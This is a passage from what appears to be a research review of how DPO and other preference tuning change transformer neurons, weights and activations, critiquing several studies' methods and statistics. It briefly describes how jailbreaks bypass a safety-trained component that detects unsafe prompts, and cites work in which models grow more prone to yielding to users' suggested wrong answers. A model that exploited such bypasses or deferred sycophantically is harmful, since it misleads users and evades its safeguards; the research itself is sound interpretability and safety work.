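so the change acts as an extra component running alongside the old one. Jain and colleagues looked at the first matrix of the MLP in the last two layers, the one that holds the keys. In the final layer, Δ*W* responded strongly to unsafe prompts and hardly at all to safe ones. The contrast was sharper for DPO than for supervised fine-tuning, and sharper at higher learning rates.

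They also found that Δ*W* writes mostly in directions that the old matrix can't produce. Some of this follows from the matrix's shape. In a standard transformer, it maps the stream to four times as many neurons as the stream has numbers, so at least three quarters of the possible output directions are ones it can't produce, and even a random change would lie mostly among them. Ordinary instruction tuning is a more informative comparison, and its changes stayed closer to what the old matrix already produced.

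Deleting the old computation would require Δ*W* *x* to cancel *W*<sub>old</sub> *x*, which a perpendicular vector can't do. But it can still reduce individual neurons' inputs to zero. If the old matrix gives two neurons inputs of (1, 1) and the change adds (−1, 1), the two vectors are perpendicular, yet their sum is (0, 2), so the first neuron receives no input. The old pattern survives as a whole, but some of its neurons stop working on those prompts.

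Jain and colleagues tested the role of Δ*W* by adding different multiples of it to the old weights. As the multiple rose from 0 to 1, the model's activations on safe and unsafe prompts moved further apart. Multiples above 1 made the models with supervised safety training harder to jailbreak (to trick into answering unsafe requests), and these models still performed well on safe prompts. This kind of experiment is more informative than a similarity score because it links the weight change to behaviour.

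Such an update helps only when a prompt triggers it. On prompts that successfully jailbroke the models, Δ*W* had almost no effect, and the models processed the prompts much as if they were safe. In the synthetic setting, one kind of jailbreak succeeded 97.2% of the time against a DPO-trained model, and another succeeded 31.5% of the time. The computation behind the unsafe answer was still there, and the new component did not interfere with it. This resembles bypassing, except that training has added a component that detects unsafe prompts, and the old behaviour returns when detection fails.

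Jain and colleagues found similar patterns when they compared Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B with their chat versions on 500 natural-language instructions. These comparisons isolate the effect of safety training less well, because Δ*W* also includes changes from instruction tuning.

### A few strong directions and a long tail

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) decomposed updates differently in *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small update matrix to add to each one. Singular value decomposition then splits each update matrix into a sum of simple pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in the input and produces one direction in the output, and its singular value measures its strength.

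The comparison covered 12 combinations of model, algorithm and data, with Qwen and Llama models and both DPO and GRPO. In all of them, a few components of the weight update grew much stronger than the others during training, but the others remained. In a 500-million-parameter Qwen model, the largest singular value rose from about 0.0014 to 0.0170. The update stayed broad, and the effective number of components sharing its total strength fell only from 43.6 early in training to 42.0 at the end, out of a possible 64.

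Zhang, Jin and colleagues loaded parts of a finished DPO update into the original model to find out what each part does. The "head" was the 16 strongest pieces of each matrix's update, and the "tail" was everything else. They did this for two training runs, one weighted towards short, direct problems and the other towards multi-step ones. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Update loaded into the original model | Direct run, familiar tasks | Direct run, unfamiliar tasks | Multi-step run, familiar tasks | Multi-step run, unfamiliar tasks |
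|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.161 | 0.086 | 0.161 | 0.086 |
| Full update | 0.226 | 0.063 | 0.210 | 0.013 |
| Head only | 0.007 | 0.048 | 0.026 | 0.175 |
| Tail only | 0.157 | 0.089 | 0.159 | 0.083 |

On familiar tasks, accuracy improves only when the head and tail are both present. In the direct run, adding the tail alone to the original model barely changes accuracy, from 0.161 to 0.157. The head alone lowers it to 0.007, and adding the tail to the head raises it to 0.226. The paper concludes that the head has the dominant effect on behaviour, and the head does cause the largest departure from the original model, but on these tasks that departure is a collapse in accuracy.

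The tail also seems to be specific to its head. When the researchers combined the head from one run with the tail from the other, the mixture behaved much more like the head alone than like either full update. A change that seems to have no effect by itself can therefore be necessary when combined with another, and nobody could have predicted this from its size.

A second experiment, which restricted the update during training, is harder to interpret. In both runs, models that could keep only the tail after each step ended with the same average scores as the original model to four decimal places. This suggests that the restriction prevented them from learning much, so the result is weak evidence about what the tail does in normal training.

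These results come from LoRA, which limits the number of pieces to the chosen rank, here 64. In a survey of seven algorithms and ten models, Mukherjee and colleagues found that training changed only 5–30% of the weights. But the changes were spread across nearly all the matrices and were nearly full-rank, meaning that they spanned almost every available direction.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki, 2026) offers a theory of why so few weights change. Under a linear approximation to training, a small number of preference pairs determine most of the update. Within each pair, the gradients from the preferred and rejected responses partly cancel, so weights that affect both responses in the same way change less. Sasaki reports evidence for both effects in GPT-2 and in models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

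If the theory is right, the cancellation protects what the two responses share, such as grammar and topic, but not a mechanism that serves only the rejected response. So a sparse update alone is no reason to expect opposing mechanisms to survive. Neither this theory nor the spectral study identifies which heads or neurons an update acts on, and Zhang, Jin and colleagues list this gap among their limitations.

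### What a similarity score can hide

A cosine similarity just above 0.99 allows an angle of about 8 degrees between two vectors, or a sideways change of up to 14% of a vector's length. The score for a whole matrix can be this high even when individual vectors change much more. If an MLP layer has 4,096 value vectors of equal length and training reverses 20 of them while leaving the rest unchanged, the similarity between the old and new matrices is still 0.990. Lee and colleagues avoided this problem by checking the toxic neurons' own vectors, but a study that reports only one number per matrix could miss the reversal of every neuron that matters.

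Small weight changes can also have a large effect when they are coordinated. Suppose a key has 1,024 weights of typical size 0.1, and an input's entries have an average size of 0.8. If training changes each weight by only 0.002, but always in the direction that lowers the match with this input, the match falls by about 1.6. That would take the neuron in the earlier example from +1.2 to −0.4, yet the key's cosine similarity with its old value would still be about 0.9998. So changes to a neuron's own weights can silence it even when those weights look unchanged. This doesn't seem to be a problem for GPT-2 medium if the reported 0.00001 is an average per weight, because the same calculation then gives a fall of only 0.008.

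Two studies could also report very different similarities for the same method if they used different learning rates. In DPO runs where rounding froze no weights, Shiromani found that raising the learning rate a hundredfold made the weight changes roughly a hundred times larger. Zhu and colleagues counted unchanged weights with a test that allows for the rounding in 16-bit weights. They found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, compared with 0.6–18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. This is a real difference between the training methods, but a weight that counts as unchanged may belong to a mechanism that no longer works, because the mechanism also depends on weights that did change.

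Comparing weights can show whether a neuron could still produce its opposing effect, but not whether training has bypassed or outweighed it. A neuron with the same key and value vectors still writes the same opposing output when the residual stream activates it, even if a later component cancels that output. In GPT-2 medium, the toxic neurons' activations on actual prompts fell after training, which suggested that they were being bypassed rather than outweighed.

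## Copying activations between the tuned and untuned model

Yang and colleagues used activation patching to test whether DPO makes a model less toxic mainly by reducing the activations of its toxic neurons. They ran the original model but gave chosen neurons the activations they have after training. In four models, patching the most toxic neurons reproduced only a small part of DPO's effect.

### Patching the toxic neurons

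Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B on preference pairs of the kind Lee and colleagues used. They set the learning rate to ten times the earlier one and tuned a KL penalty to protect each model's perplexity. The value vectors still had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 with their values before training.

They tested the models on the same 1,199 prompts as the earlier study and scored the continuations with Detoxify, a classifier that estimates how likely a text is to be toxic. For the patch, they averaged each neuron's post-DPO activation over all the prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. They then selected the 256 neurons whose value vectors aligned best with a toxicity probe and ran the original model with those neurons set to their post-DPO averages.

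| Toxicity score | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original with 256 toxic neurons patched | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Share of DPO's reduction | 23.9% | 3.1% | 2.5% | 16.5% |

A stricter selection kept only neurons with a recognisably toxic word among the ten words their value vectors promote most. This left 59 neurons in GPT-2 medium and between 3 and 14 in each of the other models. Patching them reproduced even less of the reduction, 19.7% in GPT-2 medium and under 2% in the other models.

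*Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO*, the workshop version of this work, used a different method to calculate the 31.8% it attributed to deactivated toxic neurons. That method adds up what neurons write along the probe's direction, whereas patching also captures how later layers respond, so the two figures needn't agree.

Setting a neuron to its post-DPO average changes its typical level, but it also removes the neuron's variation between prompts, as mean ablation does. A cleaner comparison would also set the same neurons to their pre-DPO averages and measure the difference between the two results. Losing the variation probably matters little for 256 neurons out of at least 98,304, but Yang and colleagues went on to patch more than half of the neurons in each model.

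If quieting the most toxic neurons recovers 3% of DPO's effect in Llama-3.1-8B, bypassing those neurons can't be the main way that DPO made this model less toxic. The offset that Lee and colleagues proposed may well exist anyway.

### Four ways to write less toxicity

To find the rest of the effect, Yang and colleagues measured how much every MLP neuron's output changed along the probe's direction. For neuron *i*, with coefficient *m* and value vector *v* before training, *m*′ and *v*′ after it, and a probe direction *w*, the reduction is

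*D*<sub>*i*</sub> = (*m*<sub>*i*</sub> *v*<sub>*i*</sub> − *m*′<sub>*i*</sub> *v*′<sub>*i*</sub>) · *w* / ‖*w*‖.

A positive *D* means the neuron writes less toxicity than before DPO. They sorted these neurons into four groups by whether the value vector points with the probe (toxic) or against it (anti-toxic) and whether the average activation before DPO was positive or negative. The hypothetical examples below use value vectors that contribute +2 or −2 along the probe per unit of activation.

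| Value vector | Activation before DPO | Example change in activation | Toxicity written | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic (+2) | Positive | 1.00 to 0.70 | +2.00 to +1.40 | 0.60 |
| Toxic (+2) | Negative | −0.05 to −0.10 | −0.10 to −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Anti-toxic (−2) | Positive | 0.50 to 0.60 | −1.00 to −1.20 | 0.20 |
| Anti-toxic (−2) | Negative | −0.10 to −0.04 | +0.20 to +0.08 | 0.12 |

DPO weakened the neurons in the first and last rows, which wrote toxicity before training and so, judging by the probe, were opposing components. It strengthened the neurons in the middle rows, which already wrote against toxicity. The account based on toxic neurons covers only the first row.

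In Llama-3.1-8B, each group holds about a quarter of the neurons with positive *D*. The split is uneven in GPT-2 medium because 87% of its neurons have a negative average activation. Anti-toxic neurons with negative activations make up 51% of the total, and toxic neurons with positive activations make up only 7%.

Yang and colleagues also observed that activations fell in the toxic groups and rose in the anti-toxic ones, and took this as a sign that DPO shifts each neuron according to its orientation. But the way the neurons were selected guarantees this pattern. When value vectors hardly change, *D* is roughly (*m* − *m*′) times the value vector's projection on the probe, so *D* can be positive for a toxic neuron only if its activation fell, and for an anti-toxic neuron only if its activation rose.

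### Whether the other half is opposition or drift

*D* is positive for 58% of neurons in GPT-2 medium, 53% in Llama-3.1-8B and 52% in the other two models. The rest contributed more to toxicity after DPO than before. Yang and colleagues describe this as a balance of opposing effects in which the reductions slightly exceed the increases.

However, drift would also produce a near-even split. If training nudged every neuron in ways unrelated to toxicity, about half would move in each direction. The Gemma-2-2B result would look the same if 96.5% of neurons moved at random and the other 3.5% all moved away from toxicity.

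Drift produces a net reduction in toxicity if the neurons' shifts have even a very slight common tendency. Suppose 240,000 neurons each shift at random by about 1 unit. The shifts nearly cancel, typically leaving a total of around 490 units in either direction. If the shifts instead average 0.05 units in the direction away from toxicity, only 52% of the neurons move that way, but the total is 12,000 units.

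Several of the study's results favour drift. The correlation between a neuron's shift in activation and its alignment with the probe was between 0.001 and 0.004 in the four models, and Yang and colleagues call the shifts "largely random". In the workshop version, they refer to "noisy neuron adjustments". In their EMNLP 2025 abstract, they write that DPO "induces" distributed shifts, but another version of the paper uses "balances" instead.

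The correlations are lower than the split would suggest. If shifts and alignments both followed bell curves centred on zero, a 52% majority would require a correlation of about 0.06 and a 58% majority about 0.25. The mismatch could come from a few extreme values or from a shift shared by all neurons, which wouldn't affect the correlation, but the paper doesn't resolve this.

Activations also tended to move towards zero, which Yang and colleagues regard as probably a statistical artefact. Shrinking an activation weakens whatever the neuron writes. This lowers toxicity if the neuron was writing toxicity and raises it if the neuron was writing against it. So general shrinkage would overfill the first and last groups in the table, and the data fit that. Those two groups hold 51% of the neurons with positive *D* in Llama-3.1-8B, where shrinkage was weakest, and 57–60% in the other models. (In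 GPT-2 medium, the large number of negative activations also affects the shares.)

To check the opposing half, Yang and colleagues took every neuron that had moved towards toxicity and copied its tuned activation into the original model. Toxicity scores rose to 0.853 in GPT-2 medium, 0.536 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.686 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.611 in Mistral-7B. This confirms that movement along the probe affects what the model writes, but it doesn't distinguish opposition from random drift, because selecting only these neurons leaves out the ones that would cancel their effect. In the example of 240,000 randomly shifting neurons, the shifts in the half that moved towards toxicity add up to about 96,000 units. Patching in that half would make the model more toxic even though no neuron had any systematic role.

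Repeating the training would be more informative. If a neuron moves towards toxicity because of its role in the network, it should do so again when DPO runs with a different random seed or sample of pairs, whereas drift should mostly change from run to run. Another control would be to train on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected labels shuffled. If that also gave a split near 50%, we could learn almost nothing about DPO from the split. Yang and colleagues ran neither control, so the evidence for organised opposition among these neurons is weak.

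Whatever the cause, 42–48% is the share of neurons that moved towards toxicity during training, not the share that still oppose the preference afterwards. An anti-toxic neuron whose activation falls from 0.60 to 0.50 is included in that share, even though it still writes against toxicity. The toxic neuron whose activation fell from 1.00 to 0.70 is excluded, but it still writes 70% as much toxicity as before. Counting the neurons that still oppose the preference would require the sign of each neuron's output after training.

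### Patching all four groups

Yang and colleagues then patched the four groups into the original model one after another, keeping the earlier patches in place.

| Groups patched into the original model | GPT-2 medium | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive activation | 0.407 | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.502 |
| + anti-toxic, negative activation | 0.216 | 0.465 | 0.337 | 0.307 |
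| + toxic, negative activation | 0.194 | 0.391 | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| + anti-toxic, positive activation (all four) | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |
| DPO, for comparison | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |

They conclude that the full patch surpasses or closely matches DPO. It surpasses DPO in GPT-2 medium and Mistral-7B. (An appendix gives Mistral-7B's DPO score as 0.221 instead of 0.191, which would widen the gap.) It comes close in Gemma-2-2B, where it reproduces 94% of the reduction, but "closely matches" is a generous description of the 85% it reproduces in Llama-3.1-8B.

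The patch leaves out every neuron that moved towards toxicity, which Yang and colleagues give as the likely reason it outperforms DPO in two models. By the same reasoning, it should outperform DPO in all four. Since it doesn't, part of DPO's effect in the other two probably comes from something the patch omits, such as changes in the attention layers or activations that depend on the prompt.

Patching also slightly reduced text quality. Yang and colleagues measured how much the models' output overlapped with real Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2 medium's overlap score fell from 0.193 to 0.170 with all four groups patched, whereas DPO left it at 0.195. The other models' scores fell less. Perplexity hardly changed, which is surprising if more than half of each model's MLP neurons stayed at fixed values throughout.

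The first two rows cover opposing neurons, which promoted toxicity before training, and the next two cover supporting neurons, which worked against it. In GPT-2 medium, weakening the opposing neurons accounts for 98% of DPO's reduction in toxicity before any supporting neuron changes. In Llama-3.1-8B, the same step accounts for only 12%, and most of the drop comes when the supporting neurons grow stronger. Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B fall in between, at 62% and 63%. These shares may depend on the order of patching, since the effects don't simply add, and Yang and colleagues report only one order. Still, weakening opposing neurons and strengthening supporting ones both seem to contribute, in proportions that differ between models, so a conclusion drawn from GPT-2 medium alone would overstate the role of weakening.

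### Changing activations by one per cent

Yang and colleagues also tried to imitate DPO without using any post-DPO activations. They sorted the original model's neurons by orientation and sign as before, and selected the 55% in each group that aligned best with the probe. They then scaled activations down by 1% in the neurons that promoted toxicity and up by 1% in those that reduced it.

This lowered toxicity to 0.203 in GPT-2 medium, 0.241 in Llama-3.1-8B, 0.216 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.125 in Mistral-7B. Toxicity was lower than after DPO in three of the models and the same in Llama-3.1-8B. Overlap with Wikipedia text was also lower than after DPO in all four models (0.196 against 0.221 in Llama-3.1-8B, for example). Editing 80% of the neurons reduced toxicity further, to 0.045 in Llama-3.1-8B, but also reduced the overlap further.

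A version that needs no probe used the difference between the average vectors of five toxic words and five friendly ones, such as "hello" and "thanks", as its direction. At the 55% setting, it reduced toxicity less than DPO did in all four models, but at 60% it reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two of them.

The experiment shows that very small changes to many neurons can reduce toxicity as much as DPO does, if the changes all act in the same direction. This makes a diffuse mechanism plausible, but it is weaker evidence that DPO works this way, because nearly half of DPO's shifts increased the neurons' contribution to toxicity.

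All of these results depend on treating toxicity as one direction. Yang and colleagues split the value vectors of 128 toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium into three main directions, which corresponded to swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of all value vectors pointed with at least one of these directions and against another, and a similar share of neurons became less toxic along one direction and more toxic along another. So the same neuron can count as opposing or supporting depending on which kind of toxicity the preference targets. The projection also measures only a neuron's direct contribution, and it applies a probe trained on the final layer to neurons in every layer. That may partly explain why the measured reductions grew towards the end of the network.

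### A preference signal in the middle layers

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that preference tuning acts through a few middle layers and a few directions. Chaudhury compared Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with its released Instruct version on 80 pairs of responses from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. For each pair, Chaudhury replaced one layer's activations in the base model with those from the tuned model and measured the change in the preference margin.

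The gains were concentrated around layer 8. Replacing activations with random noise, or with the base model's own activations, had almost no effect. Mixing in more of the tuned activations produced larger gains. Chaudhury also compressed the tuned activations to their four strongest components. At layer 9, the compressed patch raised the margin by 161.6 on average, compared with 160.3 for the full patch.

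A diffuse change in neurons can still produce a compact change in a layer's activations, because those activations are a running total of the outputs of the layers so far. Suppose 100,000 neurons each change their output by 0.001 in a shared direction and by 0.01 in a different random direction. Each neuron's change looks almost entirely random, since its cosine similarity with the shared direction is only about 0.1. In the total, though, the shared parts add up to 100, while the random parts mostly cancel, leaving a length of about 3. Patching the total would therefore show a single direction that is hard to see in any one neuron. Patching the stream at layer 8 also carries over the earlier layers' contributions, so a peak there doesn't mean that training changed layer 8 itself.

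Both descriptions could therefore be true of one model. But Chaudhury's evidence for the compact description has several weaknesses.

- The comparison may not isolate preference tuning. Figures in the paper label the tuned model "DPO", but the text says that it went through supervised fine-tuning, and Chaudhury's own summary, *Alignment may be localized*, describes training on supervised examples of preferred behaviour.
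- The four components come from the tuned activations themselves and not from the difference between the two models. They may capture what dominates any activation in that layer, whether or not training changed it. The paper also gives two figures for the variance they retain, about 15% in the text and 98.6% in a table.
- Late layers had little effect, which is odd. If a patch replaces the whole residual stream near the end of the network, the base model should produce nearly the same output as the tuned one. A small effect there would mean that tuning barely changed the margin on these pairs, in which case a gain of 160 in the middle layers can't be a measure of what tuning did.
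- The reverse patch, from the base model into the tuned one, changed little. So the middle-layer activations can raise the base model's margin, but the tuned model doesn't seem to need them.

*GRAFT* makes a cleaner comparison, between instruction-tuned models and the same models after preference training. In four such pairs, representations changed most at layer 14, layer 20 or layers 29–30, depending on the model, so the largest change isn't always in the middle of the network.

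Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, ran a stronger patching test, although they studied the stage after DPO. They compared DPO checkpoints of Tulu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B with checkpoints trained further by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The models' tendency to move towards a wrong answer suggested by the user grew during this later stage. Swapping the attention patterns of six middle layers between checkpoints shifted each one 61–73% of the way to the other's level of this tendency.

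In Tulu-3-8B, some of the first random sets of layers used as controls did just as well, but these included layer 17, which contains an important head for the behaviour. New random sets that avoided the relevant layers all moved less than 30% of the difference. When the preferred response is the correct answer, these models also show an opposing effect that grows stronger after DPO.

### Whether one added vector reproduces DPO

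The simplest account is that DPO amounts to adding the same vector to the residual stream on every prompt. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue for this in *D-STEER*, using both mathematics and experiments.

By the formula for the one-token margin, DPO pushes the final residual stream along *e*<sub>w</sub> − *e*<sub>l</sub>. Raina and colleagues infer from this that the push is nearly the same for all prompts. But each pair of tokens has its own direction, and the one that favours "No" over "Never" need not match the one that favours "Mary" over "John". Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) point out in *MetaSteer* that the formula alone doesn't imply a common direction. For longer responses, the formula holds exactly only at the position where the two responses first diverge.

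The experiments are more persuasive. Raina and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and recorded how its final-layer activations shifted on held-out prompts. Most shifts had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96 with the average shift. When they decomposed the shifts, the second-strongest component was typically less than a tenth as strong as the first. Subtracting the average shift from the trained model's activations nearly restored the original behaviour.

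However, this last result follows almost automatically at the final layer. If every prompt's shift is close to the average in direction and size, subtracting the average returns the activations to roughly where they started, and only the unembedding comes after that. The agreement is also looser than a cosine similarity of 0.94 suggests, because the perpendicular component is still about a third as long as the shift itself. Raina and colleagues define their vector both as the average shift and as a difference between token vectors, and treat the two as interchangeable without showing that they are the same.

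A fairer test adds one vector to the original model and compares the result with DPO. Yang and colleagues ran something close to this as a baseline, subtracting a multiple of the toxicity probe from the final layer. This achieved 70% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 63% in Llama-3.1-8B, 94% in Gemma-2-2B and 50% in Mistral-7B. Larger multiples lowered toxicity further but made the models worse at predicting text. The probe isn't necessarily the best single direction, so another vector might do better. *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* (2024), for instance, optimises a vector directly with an objective modelled on DPO's. Such a vector can show that one direction is enough to produce a preference, but not that ordinary DPO finds the same solution.

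Matching the target behaviour is also a weak test, because a model can pass it with little of the fine-tuned model's competence. Gupta and colleagues took the difference in activations between a supervised fine-tuned model and its base at one early layer and added it to the base. The altered model gave in to suggested wrong answers in 87% of test cases, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned model, while adding a random direction had no such effect. But without a suggestion, the altered model answered only 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 79% for the fine-tuned model.

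*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) reports a closer match for image generators. Added vectors closed 88% of the gap between the original model's outputs and those of one tuned model, and 69% for another. Random vectors of the same size made the images worse. *D-STEER* gives no comparable figures for how much of DPO's effect an added vector reproduces.

How well a single vector works may depend on the preference being trained. Jafari and colleagues used a DPO objective to train small additions to the attention layers, whose effect can vary with the prompt. They then compared the resulting shifts with fixed steering directions for 150 concepts. A fixed direction matched changes of language or output format better than changes in how a text frames an argument. Toxicity, which a single probe captures fairly well, may be one of the easier cases for a single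 vector.

Even a perfect match at the final layer would not show whether training removed the opposing components or outweighed them, because both can shift the final residual stream by the same vector. The size of the shift on different prompts, which cosine similarity ignores, would be more informative than its direction. If training removed a component, the shift should be large on prompts where that component was strongly active before training and close to zero where it was inactive. If training added a constant push, the shift should be about the same size on every prompt.

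## Switching off components one at a time

Ablating the tuned model's own components tests more directly whether they still push against the preference, which activation patching between models doesn't show. Zhang and colleagues did this with several language models and compared the results before and after DPO. They conclude that DPO substantially reorganises the components' effects and can weaken opposing ones, but doesn't guarantee their removal. They provide good evidence that opposition persists but only limited evidence that it weakens.

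### The margin with and without a component

The method is called Residual Competition Maps. For an input *x* and a component *i*, Zhang and colleagues compare the normal preference margin *C*(*x*) with the margin after zero ablation of the component, *C*<sub>−*i*</sub>(*x*). The component's effect is

Δ<sub>*i*</sub>(*x*) = *C*(*x*) − *C*<sub>−*i*</sub>(*x*).

Supporting components therefore have positive effects, and opposing components have negative ones.

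The main test uses ConFiQA, the set of questions in which a supplied passage contradicts what the model learned in training and the preferred answer is the one in the passage. It imitates an application that looks up documents and needs the model to answer from them.

Most answers are longer than one token, so the margin has to be defined over whole phrases. For each token of an answer, Zhang's team take its logit minus the highest logit of any other token, then average over the answer. The margin is the average for the passage's answer minus the average for the memorised one. They feed both answers to the model as if it had written them, and zero the component only at the positions where the model predicts answer tokens. This leaves the component's effects during the reading of the passage unchanged.

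When the question is who owns Arsenal F.C., the passage gives Kering, and the memorised answer is Kroenke Sports & Entertainment. Llama-3-8B gives the preferred answer, "Kering", even before DPO. But attention layer 1 has an effect of −6.805 on this input, while layer 30 has an effect of +1.758. Asked who created the series *The Great*, the model follows the passage and names J. K. Rowling, although layer 18 has an effect of −3.406. A model can evidently give the preferred answer even when some of its layers work strongly against it.

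The size of layer 1's effect needs some caution, though. After "Kroenke", the rest of the company's name is easy to predict, and a layer that helps to finish the name raises the memorised answer's score even if it has no influence on which answer the model starts. If the name has four tokens and zeroing a layer lowers the scores of only the last three, by 9 logits each, the layer's average effect is −6.75 even though it doesn't affect the choice between Kering and Kroenke. Zhang and colleagues don't report the effect on the first token alone, but they do point out that a change in these scores doesn't establish that the model would give a different answer.

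### Opposing layers before and after DPO

Zhang and colleagues measured the effect of each of Llama-3-8B's 32 attention layers on 300 ConFiQA inputs. On 283 of the inputs, at least one layer had an effect above +0.5 and at least one had an effect below −0.5. This count is less striking than it sounds, because 32 layers give many chances to cross a low threshold. If each layer had a 10% chance of crossing it in each direction, independently of the others, about 280 inputs would have layers that cross it in both directions.

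Before DPO, the mean effect was positive for 18 of the 32 layers and negative for 4, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. For 23 layers, the effect also changed direction between inputs, passing the threshold in each direction on at least a tenth of them.

Zhang's team compared the model with a version that another group had trained with DPO to follow supplied passages. A layer's effect on an input differed between the two models by 1.00 on average (95% interval 0.97 to 1.04). That is a large change, since the typical size of layer 14's effect before DPO was 1.09. But the average ignores direction, so it would be the same whether every opposing effect had shrunk by 1 or grown by 1.

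The mean effect changed sign in eight layers and stayed negative in eleven. In eight of those eleven, the 95% interval lay below zero. The intervals treat each layer separately, so if no layer opposed the preference on average, we would still expect about one of the 32 intervals to lie below zero by chance, well short of eight. DPO therefore didn't remove the opposition in this model. One set of inputs is enough to show this, because removal requires the effect to be gone on all inputs.

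As for whether DPO weakened the opposition, the number of reliably opposing layers seems to have doubled, from 4 to 8, but the two counts appear in different parts of the paper and may not be comparable. Zhang and colleagues describe two ConFiQA scans, one that scores a single wording of each answer and one that takes the best score among several accepted wordings. They don't state which scan produced which count. The table with the 4 layers lists 283 inputs, the same number as in the main results, and the comparison with DPO is in the same figure as those results, so both counts probably come from the same scan.

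Even then, a higher count wouldn't prove that opposition grew, because a layer can join the list when its effect becomes more consistent across inputs, even if the average doesn't change. To show weakening, the paper would need to report the average size of the opposing effects before and after DPO, which it doesn't. The claim that DPO "can weaken" them seems to rest on a plot of the 32 layer means and on the eight changes of sign, some presumably from opposing to supporting. This evidence reasonably supports weakening in particular layers, but not a general decline.

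### Summaries and film reviews

The summarisation results don't show a decline either. In this task, the preferred response is the better of two summaries of a Reddit post, and the margin is the difference in their average log-probability per token. Zhang and colleagues scanned whole layers, kept four supporting and four opposing layers, and then measured every attention head in those eight. LION-Llama-3-8B has public versions from before and after DPO. In both versions, all 300 inputs had positive and negative effects larger than 0.02 in magnitude. The number of heads that often acted in both directions rose from 120 to 189 of 256 after DPO.

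| Model and task | What the researchers counted | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, following a passage | Attention layers that reliably oppose on average | 4 of 32 | 8 of 32 |
| LION-Llama-3-8B, summaries | Inputs with effects of both signs | 300 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| LION-Llama-3-8B, summaries | Heads that often act in both directions | 120 of 256 | 189 of 256 |
| GPT-J-6B, summaries | Inputs with effects of both signs | 289 of 300 | 299 of 300 |
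| GPT-J-6B, summaries | Heads that often act in both directions | 27 of 128 | 89 of 128 |

(The paper doesn't name the model behind the earlier GPT-J figures, but 128 heads matches eight of GPT-J's layers.)

A general increase in the size of effects could explain the rise in two-directional heads. A head qualifies if at least 10% of its effects lie above a fixed threshold of 0.02 and at least 10% lie below −0.02. If a head's effects follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.012, about 5% lie beyond the threshold on each side and the head doesn't qualify. With a standard deviation of 0.018, about 13% do and it qualifies. So if DPO made every effect 50% larger, many more heads would qualify even if the balance between support and opposition stayed the same. It's also unclear whether the scans before and after DPO covered the same heads, since the eight layers could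 have been selected separately for each scan.

The results for sentiment were quite different. GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a classifier scored each continuation from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive), with positive reviews preferred. Of 160 heads, 52 reliably raised the score on average and none reliably lowered it. Only 28 of 300 inputs had both positive and negative effects larger than 0.01 in size, and only 3 had both larger than 0.1.

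Zhang and colleagues infer that competition varies by task, which may be right, but the scoring would hide some of the competition. When a review scores close to +1, switching off a head can hardly raise the score, so no head can appear to oppose the preference, and for the same reason no head can appear to support the preference when a review scores close to −1. No head reliably opposes positive sentiment, but some oppose it fairly often. One head's normal output lowered the score by more than 0.01 on 13.7% of inputs, or about 41. Only 28 inputs had effects of both signs, so on at least 13 inputs this head opposed the preference while no head in the scan supported it.

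### Ten reversed answers

The ConFiQA effects so far were all measured on scores for fixed answers. To see whether a single component can change what the model writes, Zhang and colleagues chose a layer-17 head in Llama-3-8B with a mean effect of −0.39. They had the model answer 866 questions with the head on and again with it zeroed. An automatic text comparison flagged 36 questions as candidates. The researchers read both answers to each in full and selected ten questions where the model affirmed the passage's answer only when the head was zeroed.

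For instance, one passage gives the genre of the *Medici* television series as superhero film. The model normally calls the series a historical drama, but without the head it replies that, according to the text, it is a superhero film. Another passage names David Leitch as the director of a *Conjuring* film. The model normally names Michael Chaves and explicitly rejects Leitch, but without the head it accepts Leitch.

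The ten cases show that one head's output can decide the model's answer, but the paper warns that they don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose them for being clear reversals. The paper also doesn't report how many answers moved away from the passage, or how many reversals an arbitrary head would produce. The experiment used the model from before DPO, so it doesn't show whether the head still had this effect after training.

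Seven of the ten altered answers begin with "According to the text" or "According to the passage", compared with one of the normal answers. This suggests that the head may influence whether the model treats the question as being about the passage or about the world. If so, it opposes this particular preference by doing something that most users would want. Ten selected cases can't settle that, but running the same ablation on questions where the passage and the facts agree could test it.

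### What zeroing can distort

Zeroing a layer puts the network in an unusual state, so a change in the margin may reflect general disruption. Disruption can also make a layer appear to oppose the preference on some inputs and support it on others when it does neither. Suppose that breaking a layer brings the margin between two answers to 0. On an input where the margin was −2, the layer appears to oppose the preference with an effect of −2. On an input where the margin was +3, it appears to support the preference with an effect of +3.

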